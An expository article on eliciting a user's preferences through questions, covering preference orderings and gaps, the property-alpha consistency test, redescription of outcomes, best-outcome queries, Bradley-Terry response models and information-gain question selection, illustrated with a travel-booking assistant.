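# Learning a user's preferences by asking questions, and resolving choices that seem to conflict

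## Preference orderings, gaps and apparent contradictions

Preference elicitation is the task of finding out what a person prefers so that someone else or a piece of software can choose on that person's behalf. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long studied preferences. Computer scientists need them because recommender systems and personal assistants cannot give satisfactory recommendations without learning what their users want, as *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence* (Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani, 2014) points out.

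Evidence about a user's preferences comes from their past choices and their answers to questions. Past choices require no extra effort from the user, but they leave many comparisons unresolved and sometimes seem to contradict each other. Questions can help with both problems, but answering them takes the user's time.

A small example is enough to show how this works. A software assistant books travel for Maya, who goes either by train or by plane. For each trip it records four circumstances, meaning features of the situation that Maya does not choose at the moment of booking. So far it has seen two trips:

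| Purpose | Distance | Company | Season | Maya's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| work | short | alone | winter | train |
| holiday | long | with children | summer | plane |

### Outcomes, orderings and gaps

An outcome is a full description of what Maya gets, including the circumstances in which she gets it. "Train, on a short work trip, alone, in winter" is an outcome, but "train" by itself is not, because it leaves out the circumstances. Four circumstances with two values each make 16 situations, and two modes of travel in each situation make 32 outcomes.

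The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparison, such as Maya preferring the train to the plane. A preference ordering collects such comparisons into a ranking from better to worse. The ranking has to be transitive, so if Maya also prefers the plane to the coach, she prefers the train to the coach. It is complete if it ranks every pair, but it doesn't have to be. Pigozzi and colleagues build everything from one relation, "at least as good as". If the train and the plane are each at least as good as the other for Maya, she is indifferent between them. If neither is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable for her, and her ordering is incomplete.

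A gap is a pair of outcomes that the assistant cannot yet rank using its model of Maya. Say she now has to visit a client far away, alone, in winter. The distance matches the trip she took by plane, but the other three circumstances match the trip she took by train. Her past choices don't show which she would prefer here, and the assistant could only guess that distance matters most. Of the 16 pairs that Maya could face when booking, her two trips settle two, which leaves 14 gaps.

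Those 16 are a small part of the whole. Thirty-two outcomes form 496 pairs, and the other 480 compare outcomes under different circumstances, such as the train on a short work trip against the plane on a long family holiday. No booking page offers that choice. The assistant can mostly leave such pairs alone, because it needs to know only which of the available options is best. (They would start to matter if Maya asked it to choose the destination as well.)

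So far the gap has been in the model, but Maya herself may also have no settled view. *Preferences* distinguishes cases in which a person would arrive at one definite ranking on reflection, cases in which several rankings could equally well emerge, and cases in which the person cannot compare the two things at all. A question reveals an existing preference in the first case, but may itself create one in the second. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which concerns the human ratings that developers use to train language models, emphasizes this second possibility. It draws on psychological work showing that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient, so that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. The paper still sees some value in such answers, because someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference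 that a system can use.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most decision theorists require only that incomplete preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that the missing rankings can be filled in without breaking transitivity. This standard suits an assistant well. Maya's fourteen gaps limit what the assistant can do for her without asking, but they are not a sign of irrationality.

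### Watching and asking

Passive learning means inferring preferences from choices that the system did not arrange, like Maya's two trips. Active learning means inferring them from the user's answers to queries, which are questions that the system selects. The usual reason for selecting queries carefully is cost. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that learning preferences typically takes expensive labelled data, and that active learning reduces the amount needed.

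*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives an example of a gap in what a robot knows about a user's preferences. The user teaches the robot to carry a mug of coffee by demonstrating the movement, but pays little attention to how close the mug passes to a person. The demonstrations therefore don't make clear what distance the user prefers. The robot could request more demonstrations, but the user has already struggled to show this preference that way. Instead, the robot generates two movements that differ in their distance to the person and asks which one the user prefers.

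A query needs to state the circumstances of the choice. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a summary of a patient and two clinical results for a clinician to compare in such a patient. The summary is included because the right trade-off can depend on the patient. For instance, tolerance for a side effect legitimately varies with age. A similar query for Maya would be "For a long work trip, alone, in winter, would you prefer the train or the plane?"

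An answer is weaker evidence than a booking in one respect, because Maya doesn't have to live with the consequences. *Preferences* notes that one can read answers as introspective reports or as another form of behaviour, which other motives such as privacy or status can influence. But asking is the only way to learn about comparisons that nobody gets to make in practice, including Maya's 480.

### The consistency test

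If Maya has a single ordering and always takes the best option available, her choices must satisfy a condition that economists call property α. As Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) state it in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, an option that a person chooses from a set must still be the choice from any subset that contains it. Removing options that the person didn't choose should not change the choice.

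We need a third option to show how the test works. Suppose that for one kind of trip, with all four circumstances fixed, the assistant can offer a morning train, a night train and a plane.

- *A pair that passes.* From all three, Maya picks the plane. When the night train is full and only the morning train and the plane remain, she picks the plane again.
- *A pair that fails.* From all three, Maya picks the morning train. When the night train is full, she picks the plane.

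In the failing pair, her first choice puts the morning train above the plane and her second does the reverse, so no ordering fits both choices.

Conversely, if we know what Maya would choose from every possible set and all those choices pass the test, we can build an ordering that reproduces them. We put her choice from the full set first, remove it, put her choice from what is left second, and continue until no options remain. In any smaller set, the option we removed earliest was her choice from a larger set containing all the others, so by property α it must also be her choice from the smaller set. The test is fairly demanding. With three options, there are 24 ways to assign a choice to every set, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that only six of them come from an ordering.

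An assistant that has seen only a handful of choices can miss a contradiction if it compares two choices only when one set of options contains the other. Suppose Maya picks the morning train over the plane, the plane over the night train, and the night train over the morning train. None of these three pairs contains another, so this comparison finds no conflict. But the choices form a circle, and whichever option she picked from all three would conflict with one of those choices. So the assistant has to look for circles too.

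An ordering that ranks all options as equally good is compatible with any choices, even ones that seem to conflict, so it is useless for predicting them. Osborne and Rubinstein therefore require the chosen option to be the unique best one.

### Contradictions that come from the description

If the model includes only the mode of travel, Maya's two trips have the same options, train and plane, but she chose the train once and the plane once. These two observed choices are in conflict, meaning that no single ordering over the outcomes, as represented in the model, can produce both.

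The conflict disappears when the description includes distance. There are then four outcomes: short trip by train, short trip by plane, long trip by train, and long trip by plane. Maya's first choice ranks the two short trips, and her second ranks the two long ones. Of the 24 ways to order four outcomes, six agree with both choices. Maya can therefore prefer the train on short trips and the plane on long ones under a single ordering that never changes. Her choices looked contradictory because the model had the same name for two different outcomes.

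Osborne and Rubinstein give an older example of the same kind, from Luce and Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak. When the waiter adds that snails and frog's legs are also available, the diner, who detests both, switches to steak. This switch fails the test, unless the diner takes the snails as a sign of a good kitchen. In that case, the diner prefers high-quality steak to salmon and salmon to low-quality steak, and the two choices are consistent. Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, argues that the best-known counterexamples to the test all leave out of the description some feature that was crucial to the choice.

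When two of Maya's choices conflict, I think a good first explanation for her assistant to consider is a missing circumstance. The assistant can't tell which one from her two trips, because they differ in all four circumstances. "Train for work, plane for holidays" fits them just as well as the rule about distance.

### How far redescription can go

If the assistant may always add detail until a conflict disappears, no behaviour could count as inconsistent. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) illustrates this problem, which the philosopher John Broome raised, with two characters. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. Splitting "home"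 into a cowardly and a non-cowardly version removes the circle and leaves a sensible ordering. Herb wants only the highest return on his money, but his feelings about three car companies' shares are circular. Treating "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" and "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" as separate outcomes would remove this circle too, but it would explain nothing, and the same method would work for anyone with circular preferences.

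The assistant could use Herb's trick by recording the date as part of each outcome. Every trip would then be a unique outcome, so no two of Maya's choices could conflict, but the assistant could learn nothing about her next trip from her past ones.

Something other than the choices themselves has to limit how outcomes are described. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to objectives, values or norms. Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović thinks that this proposal and its rivals all fail, and would rather give up the idea that transitivity binds every rational person in every domain. An assistant trying to serve Maya doesn't need to establish that she is rational, but it still needs someone to decide which circumstances belong in the description.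 Giordani and colleagues make such a decision with clinical specialists. They accept that a patient's ethnicity may help predict how well a drug works, but exclude it when judging whether tremor is preferable to cognitive impairment.

The person is the other authority on whether a finer description of the options is legitimate. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a proposal by James Dreier that amounts to asking Maurice whether he chose the mountains because he cares what it means to reject them for home. The finer description is legitimate if he does care, but not if he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular. Mamou objects that this question can miss the relevant reason. A second character, Mauricette, also has circular preferences, but hers come from the homesickness she feels in Rome when she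 could have stayed at home, and a question about mountains would not reveal that. This seems to me a sound objection to a theory of rationality. For an assistant, it is mainly a warning that asking about the wrong circumstance can use up Maya's patience without resolving the conflict.

### Contradictions that remain

Some choices conflict under any reasonable description of the options. Osborne and Rubinstein report an online experiment in which about 1,300 people answered each of two questions. Offered camera A (average rating 9.1, 6 megapixels) or camera B (8.3, 9 megapixels), 48% took A. When the options also included camera C (8.1, 7 megapixels), which is worse than B on both counts, 30% took A, 68% took B and 2% took C. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 in 100 switched from A to B, and each of them failed the test. Someone who chooses B takes home the same camera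 whether or not C is offered, even if B is redescribed as "the camera that beats C". Unlike the snails, C doesn't seem to be evidence about the quality of A or B.

People also contradict their earlier choices when the options stay the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, brought ten participants back after three days to judge the same pairs of responses, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, and many of the original preferences may have been slight. But slips and changes of mind are also possible, so it would be odd to look for a hidden circumstance behind every one of the remaining 32%.

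The assistant can ask Maya a question to fill a gap or to explain an apparent conflict. "For a long work trip, alone, in winter, would you take the train or a plane?" fills a gap, and her answer adds a ranking to the model without changing how the model describes outcomes. "You took the train in winter and flew in summer. Was that because of the distance?" addresses a conflict, and her answer may change that description. Maya might confirm that distance was the reason, name a circumstance that the assistant has never recorded, or say that she booked the flight by mistake.

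## Asking which outcome is best under a chosen condition

The question about the long work trip gave Maya two outcomes to choose from, but there are usually more. Suppose Maya is visiting the distant client alone in winter, and the assistant finds a night train, a morning train, a plane and a coach. It could ask her to compare these two at a time, or it could ask a single best-outcome query, which asks for the best outcome among all those that meet a condition.

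### How the query works

The assistant picks a condition, here "a long work trip, alone, in winter". Maya names the best outcome that meets it, say the night train. The assistant then ranks the night train above every other outcome that meets the condition. One answer about k outcomes therefore settles k − 1 pairs, or three pairs when there are four outcomes. The answer doesn't show how the remaining outcomes compare with each other.

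A condition can restrict the options as well as the circumstances. If Maya is asked, "Suppose there were no flights. What would you take then?", she answers with her best outcome among those without a plane. Her answer is useful when a strike cancels flights.

Conditions that leave circumstances open need more care. "A work trip" covers eight of Maya's 16 situations, and the best outcome across all eight might be a short journey by train, alone, in summer. From that, the assistant learns what kind of work trip Maya enjoys, but not what to book for a long one in winter. To decide what to book, it needs a condition that fixes every circumstance in the model and leaves open only what Maya can choose.

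Maya names a complete outcome, so her answer avoids an ambiguity found in general statements. If she says "I prefer trains to planes", she may mean that every train beats every plane, or only that for every plane there is some train she likes better. If the good trains are full, the assistant should book even the worst train on the first reading, but may have to book the plane on the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) lists several such readings, each a way to extend a ranking of single outcomes to groups of outcomes.

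### Best(φ) and where it comes from

Best(φ) is the set of best outcomes among those that satisfy the condition φ. The idea comes from the logic of obligation, where Bengt Hansson proposed in 1969 to interpret conditional obligations through a preference relation. On this account, "B is obligatory, given A" is true when B holds in all the best situations among those where A holds. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gave a complete set of axioms for the proposal.

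David Lewis treated conditional obligation in a similar way in *Counterfactuals* (1973), and compared four such treatments in an essay published the following year. The essay, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (Lewis, 2000), uses a robbery as its example. Nobody ought to rob you, but if somebody has, others ought to help you. The robbery rules out the best possibilities, and in the best of those that remain, you get help.

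Lewis defines a function that picks out the best members of any set. Its main rule extends property α, from the consistency test, to sets that can have several best members. If a set X inside a larger set Y contains at least one of the best members of Y, then the best members of X are exactly the best members of Y that X contains. So once Maya has picked the night train out of four outcomes, an assistant doesn't have to ask her again when the plane is no longer available. Lewis also shows how to get a ranking back from such a function, by counting one outcome as at least as good as another if it is among the best of the two. An assistant could therefore, in principle, learn the whole ranking by asking which outcomes are best.

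*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) applied the idea to software that acts for a user. The formula I(B|A), read as "ideally B given A", is true when B holds in all the most preferred situations where A holds. A robot can use such statements to determine that it should bring tea if it can't bring coffee. Boutilier expects users to volunteer these statements, whereas in a best-outcome query the system supplies A and the user supplies the rest.

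The assistant cannot realistically ask about everything. Boutilier notes that determining a full ranking takes, even with luck, at least as many questions as there are possible situations. The number of situations doubles with every yes-or-no feature, so one more circumstance would raise Maya's 32 outcomes to 64. The assistant therefore needs a way to tell which conditions are worth asking about.

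### Finding a condition worth asking about

The assistant can check whether it already knows which outcome is best under a condition. It lists the outcomes that meet the condition and removes any that the model already ranks below another on the list. If more than one remains, there is a gap in the model.

From earlier trips, the assistant knows that the user prefers the night train to the morning train and the plane to the coach. It rules out the morning train and the coach, which leaves the night train and the plane. The model doesn't rank either one above the other, so the assistant can ask the user which they prefer.

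Six orderings of the four outcomes agree with what the assistant knows, three with a at the top and three with c. If Maya chooses a, the assistant can rule out the three with c at the top. It also learns that a beats d, because a beats c and c beats d. It then adds "the night train is full" to the condition, which leaves b, c and d. Of these, only d is known to be worse than another, so the next question is about b and c. If Maya prefers b, the ordering is complete, and if she prefers c, one more question about b and d will complete it.

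Two unbeaten outcomes indicate a gap unless the model already treats them as equally good, because if it ranked one above the other, the assistant would have struck out the lower one. A single unbeaten outcome beats everything else on the list. Each struck-out outcome is beaten by another, which is either the unbeaten outcome or is itself beaten by another, and so on. This chain can't repeat an outcome because the ordering is transitive, and the list is finite, so the chain must end at the unbeaten outcome, which by transitivity beats every other outcome in the chain.

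*Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) distinguishes two meanings of "best". An outcome is optimal if it is at least as good as every other outcome on the list, and maximal if no other is strictly better. The two meanings agree when the ordering is complete but can differ when it is incomplete. For example, if a list contains just two outcomes and the ordering doesn't relate them, both are maximal and neither is optimal. According to Parent, Hansson used the maximal reading and Spohn the optimal one. An assistant searches its own incomplete model for maximal outcomes, but when Maya says that a is best, it should take her to mean that a is optimal.

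In the example, the assistant could show Maya all four outcomes or only a and c. If its two earlier comparisons are right, her answer is equally informative either way, and the shorter list is quicker to read. But the longer list also lets her pick b or d, which would show the assistant that one of its records is wrong or that its description of the trip leaves something out.

Even when only one outcome is unbeaten under a condition, the preferences among the others can have gaps. These gaps matter only when the unbeaten outcome is unavailable, and they will show up under a narrower condition that excludes it. When many conditions contain gaps, the assistant can order the conditions by information gain, which is how much it expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty.

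### The cost of ranking eight outcomes

Suppose the assistant wants Maya's full ordering of eight outcomes and knows nothing yet about her preferences. It can build the ordering from the top, as in the consistency test, by repeatedly asking for the best remaining outcome. This takes seven answers, and the lists Maya chooses from contain 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 options in all.

Pairwise comparisons take more answers. Eight outcomes can be ranked in 8! = 40,320 orders, and no pairwise question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders still possible. Fifteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders, so some orders need at least 16 answers. Sixteen pairs contain 32 options in total.

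| Aim | Format | Answers | Options shown | Most bits per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ordering | best of the rest, repeated | 7 | 35 | 3, falling to 1 |
| Full ordering | pairwise comparisons | at least 16 in the worst case | 32 | 1 |
| Full ordering | one full ranking | 1 | 8 | 15.3 |
| Best outcome only | one best-outcome query | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Best outcome only | pairwise comparisons | 7 | 14 | 1 |

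For a full ordering, best-outcome queries require fewer than half as many answers, but they don't reduce the number of options the user has to read. The advantage is larger when the assistant needs only the best outcome, as it usually does in booking. Finding the best of eight outcomes through pairwise comparisons takes seven answers, because each of the others has to lose at least once, and the user is shown 14 options. A best-outcome query takes one answer and shows eight options.

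The last column of the table gives the most information the assistant can get from one answer. A bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, and one answer about k options carries at most log₂(k) bits. This limit follows from a result in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017). It applies when a user's preferences determine the true favourite on any list, and the chance of each mistaken answer depends only on which option is the true favourite. In that case, an answer carries exactly as much information about the user's preferences as about the true favourite on that list, and identifying one of k options takes at most log₂(k) bits. If all orders are equally likely and Maya makes no mistakes, repeated best-outcome queries reach the limit every time, and their seven answers add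 up to the required 15.3 bits.

Mistakes lower these figures. Suppose each of eight options is equally likely to be Maya's favourite, and she names a wrong one 10% of the time, with her errors spread evenly over the other seven. Her answer then carries about 2.25 bits instead of 3. A pairwise answer with the same error rate carries about 0.53 bits instead of 1. People probably make more mistakes with longer lists, but Maya's error rate on the list of eight could rise to about 37% before her answer carried less information than a perfect pairwise answer.

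Neither method can expose a contradiction if it asks as few questions as possible. Once Maya picks the best of the remaining outcomes, that outcome never appears again, so her answers will always fit some ordering, even if she answers at random. Efficient pairwise questioning has the same weakness because it skips every comparison whose result follows from earlier answers. To find conflicts, the assistant has to ask about some comparisons whose results it has already inferred.

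### Swaps, rankings, groups and ratings

A swap query compares two outcomes that differ in exactly one feature, such as the same train leaving at seven or at nine. The answer carries at most one bit, but the assistant knows which feature decided it. If Maya instead picks the night train out of four options, the assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she likes the price, the bed or the early arrival.

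Swap queries rely on preferences that hold "all else being equal". *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (2013) proposes such statements because users find them natural to assess but may struggle to rank anything beyond narrowly described outcomes. The statements can be conditional, so that one value of a feature is better when certain other features hold. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) stores them in a diagram, the conditional preference network, and shows how a program can use it to construct the best outcome that fits the available evidence. With enough swap answers, the assistant can therefore work out some best outcomes without asking for them.

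In a full ranking, the user puts all the options in order. This gives the most information per answer, but the user has to do all the sorting. One compromise is to rank only the top few options, as people did with their top three images in one format of a user study for *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025). Another is clustering, where the user picks a single best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.

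Rating options one at a time is easy, but it separates them poorly. If Maya gives a thumbs-up to every trip above a certain standard, her ratings distinguish two trips only when one is above it and the other below. On a five-point scale, at least two of eight outcomes must share a grade. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) concludes that producing a fine-grained ranking takes significantly fewer comparisons than ratings, and cites evidence that people's rating habits drift over time.

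Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, argue for combining ratings with comparisons. A few ratings show roughly which options are good, and comparisons then rank the good ones. Starting with comparisons would waste many of them, since learning which of the two worst options is better does little to identify the best. Their method beat existing ones in simulation. The same approach would suit best-outcome queries. An assistant could use quick ratings to cut a list of thirty hotels to five and then ask which of the five is best.

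### How people handle these formats

Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, ran an early side-by-side test. Their system kept an estimate of how much the user valued each option, together with its uncertainty about that estimate, and added one promising new option per round. The formats differed in what the user did with the new option:

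- *Pairwise.* The user compared it with the winner of the previous round.
- *Ranking.* The user inserted it into a ranked list of everything seen so far.
- *Clustering.* The user named the best option so far and sorted the others into groups.
- *Top-rank.* The user ranked the best few and left the rest in one group.

With simulated users, pairwise comparisons did worst. The other formats led to better options in fewer rounds and ended with better ones. Ranking generally did best, though not significantly so when the simulated users made large errors. Zintgraf and colleagues think that the richer answers gave the system a better overall picture of the user's values, which helped it pick the next option to show. But this comparison counted rounds, and a simulated user needs no extra time to sort a long list.

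The advantage disappeared when people answered the queries. Fifty online workers spent one minute on each of three formats (the study left out top-rank), judging job offers by salary, days of working from home and length of probation. They answered about 15 pairwise queries but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering queries, and all three formats led them to similarly good jobs. At that pace, sorting eight offers would take just over a minute with 16 pairwise answers and about 42 to 53 seconds with seven insertions into a ranked list. The workers liked ranking most and clustering least, although they felt the system understood them best when it asked about pairs. They were following a written description of somebody else's taste, so the study shows how people use the formats but not how well the formats bring out people's own preferences.

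People disliked clustering, which includes a best-outcome query, so they may also dislike best-outcome queries on their own. But clustering also requires sorting the other outcomes into groups, and people may have disliked that part instead. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected clustering to be the easiest format and had no good explanation for the result.

Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam also tried the system, choosing among 75 ways of controlling the traffic lights in a busy area. Both preferred ranking to comparing pairs, and needed about half as many queries with it (8 and 12, against 22 and 20). They arrived at the same setting when ranking but at different ones when comparing pairs. Each expert took longer with whichever format came first, so the times are weak evidence of which format is faster.

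In a later and larger study, *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026; written in 2022), 360 people steered a program that either summarized news articles or adjusted the colours of photos. Each person used one of six formats: rating a single option, choosing between two, rating several side by side, or ranking several in one of three ways. People took longer per screen with lists than with pairs, but not significantly longer per option. Those who rated single options spent more time on each option than those who rated several together, and went through more rounds before they stopped.

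Ou and colleagues recommend a ranked list that allows ties and lets people show how far apart the options are. In their study, people using this format left the fewest comparisons undecided, but in the text task the system's estimate of how much they valued the results was not significantly higher than with the two simpler ranking formats.

These are indirect signs of reliability. Pallone and colleagues state directly that choosing a favourite is a more robust measure than rating or fully ranking, and cite the practical success of choice-based methods. That is plausible, since a full ranking makes the user order even the worst options. But people can change their answers in any format, and in the memory experiment they did so even with simple pairwise choices.

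### Where best-outcome queries fail

The user's choice from a list of k outcomes can give the assistant at most log₂(k) bits, so a longer list can in theory reveal more, but the user has to read the options. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) makes this point about choosing the best of many AI-generated texts or images. Its system shows two at a time and keeps the current favourite until another one beats it. The paper also tests the method on pools of 1,000 candidates, too many for a user to look through. The assistant can shorten its lists by leaving out every outcome that the model already ranks below another, as it did with b and d.

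A user may never have been in the situation described. Maya can say how she would prefer to travel with a newborn, but she has to imagine doing it. Preferences can mislead even when the options are in front of the user. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) had people compare plans for solving problems and then carry plans out, and found that what people preferred did not match what helped them. Zintgraf and colleagues showed people only options that were available, because impossible ones could bias them and raise false hopes.

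A user may also reject the condition. When the assistant asks Maya which flight she would take if she had to fly, she might answer that she would take the train. Boutilier points out that "ideally B given A" is advice for cases where A is fixed, and that it is often better to change A. The assistant should therefore explain why it is asking, for instance that a strike has stopped the trains.

**Conditions without a best outcome.** If a condition leaves the price open, for every ticket there is a cheaper one that Maya would like better. Lewis discusses such endless series and notes that they can't arise with finitely many outcomes, so a query about an actual list of tickets avoids the problem.

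**Ties and incomparable options.** If Maya finds the night train and the plane equally good, a query that accepts only one answer will make her pick one, and the assistant will record a preference she doesn't have. In the study by Ou and colleagues, people who had to rank a list without ties ticked "I don't know" significantly more often than those who could place options side by side. The simplest remedy is to let Maya name several outcomes as best. The assistant then ranks all of them above the rest and treats them as equal.

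This remedy is wrong if Maya can't compare the train and the plane at all. According to *Ordering Semantics*, Lewis's rankings of possible situations allow ties but not incomparability, while Pollock's allow both. An assistant can often tell a tie from incomparability by improving one option slightly and asking again, for example by offering the same night train for ten euros less. If the train and the plane were equally good before, the cheaper train must now be better than the plane, by a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Sören Halldén's 1957 logic of "better". If Maya still can't decide, the options are probably incomparable for her, although ten euros may also be too little for her to notice. The assistant should then leave the pair unranked and stop asking about it, because Maya herself has no ranking of the two.

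## Choosing the question that reduces uncertainty most

To compare questions by information gain, the assistant needs probabilities, both for what Maya prefers and for how she would answer.

### Updating beliefs after each answer

The standard approach is Bayesian. The assistant starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis about Maya's preferences a probability. It also needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. When Maya answers, the assistant multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of her answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It uses these new probabilities, the posterior, to choose the next question.

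Suppose the assistant has not yet seen Maya travel and considers three hypotheses:

- She always takes the train (probability 0.5).
- She flies if the trip is long and otherwise takes the train (0.3).
- She flies if the children come and otherwise takes the train (0.2).

The assistant assumes that 10% of her answers are wrong. It asks how she would travel on a long trip with the children, and she says she would fly. This answer has a 10% chance if she always takes the train, and a 90% chance under each of the other hypotheses. Multiplying these chances by the hypotheses' previous probabilities gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.18. These add up to 0.5, and dividing each by 0.5 gives the new probabilities of 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36.

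Past bookings provide evidence in the same way. Maya's long summer holiday with the children would have changed the probabilities as this answer did, if her bookings fail to reflect her preferences as often as her answers do. Her short work trip alone would have changed nothing, because all three hypotheses predict the train. After both bookings, the odds between distance and children would still be 3 to 2.

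### The Bradley-Terry model

A fixed error rate is simple but unrealistic, since people are more likely to slip when they like two options almost equally. The most common response model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes the chance of each answer depend on the difference in value:

P(A over B) = e^(β·u(A)) / (e^(β·u(A)) + e^(β·u(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) is the value of A to the user, and β measures how closely the user's choices follow those values. With β = 1, a user picks each of two equally valued options 50% of the time, and picks the better option 73% of the time when the values differ by 1, 90% when they differ by 2.2 and 99% when they differ by 4.6. For a best-outcome query about several options, the numerator stays the same and the denominator sums the terms for all of them.

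Adding ten points to the value of every option changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in value (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Doubling all the values and halving β also leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary too.

Systems that use this model often treat the value of an option as a weighted sum of its features. A hypothesis is a set of weights, which might include how much a long trip or the presence of children counts in favour of flying. There are infinitely many possible sets, so programs usually work with a random sample drawn according to the current probabilities.

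### What a question is worth

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an answer is "plane" with probability p and "train" otherwise, its entropy is

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The information gain of a question is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if the assistant knew Maya's preferences. The entropy of the predicted answer is high when the assistant can't tell what she will say, but some of that uncertainty may come from her own mistakes and hesitation, which would remain even if the assistant knew her preferences. Subtracting that part leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing what she prefers. Stanford's course materials, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, summarize the aim as asking a question where the model is uncertain but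 the person can answer clearly.

For the three original hypotheses, the gains are:

| Trip in the question | Chance that Maya prefers the plane | Gain with no errors | Gain with 10% errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| long, alone | 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 0.46 bits |
| short, with children | 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.36 bits |
| long, with children | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| short, alone | 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

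If the assistant asks only about the long trip and Maya makes no errors, she says "plane" only if distance matters most to her. That has probability 0.3, so the gain is H(0.3) = 0.88 bits. With 10% errors, she says "plane" with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34, and the entropy of her answer is H(0.34) = 0.92 bits. But her errors would leave H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of entropy even if the assistant knew her preferences, so the gain is about 0.46 bits.

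Information gain can also be calculated as the expected drop in uncertainty about the preferences themselves, which always gives the same result. The three hypotheses start with an entropy of 1.49 bits. If Maya answers without error, "train" for the long trip with children leaves only the hypothesis that she always takes the train, so the entropy falls to 0. "Plane" leaves the other two hypotheses at 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The two answers are equally likely, so the average remaining entropy is 0.49 bits and the expected drop is 1 bit.

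The idea is older than its use in preference learning. Pallone and colleagues trace it to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956.

### One question at a time

Finding the best series of questions in advance is in general NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) therefore choose one question at a time, picking the one with the highest gain given the answers so far. They prove that this greedy method obtains at least 95% of the information that the best possible series would, if it asks about three times as many questions.

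Pallone and colleagues have a stronger result for fixed error rates. If the system can construct any options, greedy selection reduces entropy as much as any plan could. For example, with a 10% error rate, a system that can always construct a two-option question with evenly split predictions gains the maximum of 0.53 bits from every question, so planning ahead can't increase the total.

Greedy selection also works well for Maya. If she makes no errors, asking first about the long trip with children identifies her preferences in 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.7 when the first question is about the long trip alone and 1.8 when it is about the short trip with children. No series of yes-or-no questions could average fewer than 1.49, the entropy of the three hypotheses in bits.

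### Questions that nobody can answer

An influential earlier method, introduced in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), used a different score. It chose each question to remove as much "volume" as possible from the space of hypotheses, which means taking the most probability away from hypotheses that the answer contradicts. In a simulated driving task, the method learned the desired behaviour faster than methods that didn't select or construct questions this way. The researchers then tested it with people.

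Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in this score. The expected volume removed equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. With two options, it reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the assistant predicts that both answers are equally likely, whatever the reason. Suppose the assistant asks Maya to choose between two identical trains. Her answer would reveal nothing about her preferences, but she is equally likely to pick either train under every hypothesis, so the question scores 0.5. It ties with the question about the long trip with children and beats the useful question about the long trip alone, which scores only 0.45 if 10% of answers are wrong.

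The question about the identical trains has an information gain of zero because the two entropies being subtracted are equal. The predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit, and that would still be 1 bit if the assistant knew everything about Maya's preferences.

According to Bıyık and colleagues, the older score had worked because the programs that searched for the best question usually stopped at other questions before they found the pointless one, and the questions they stopped at were often informative.

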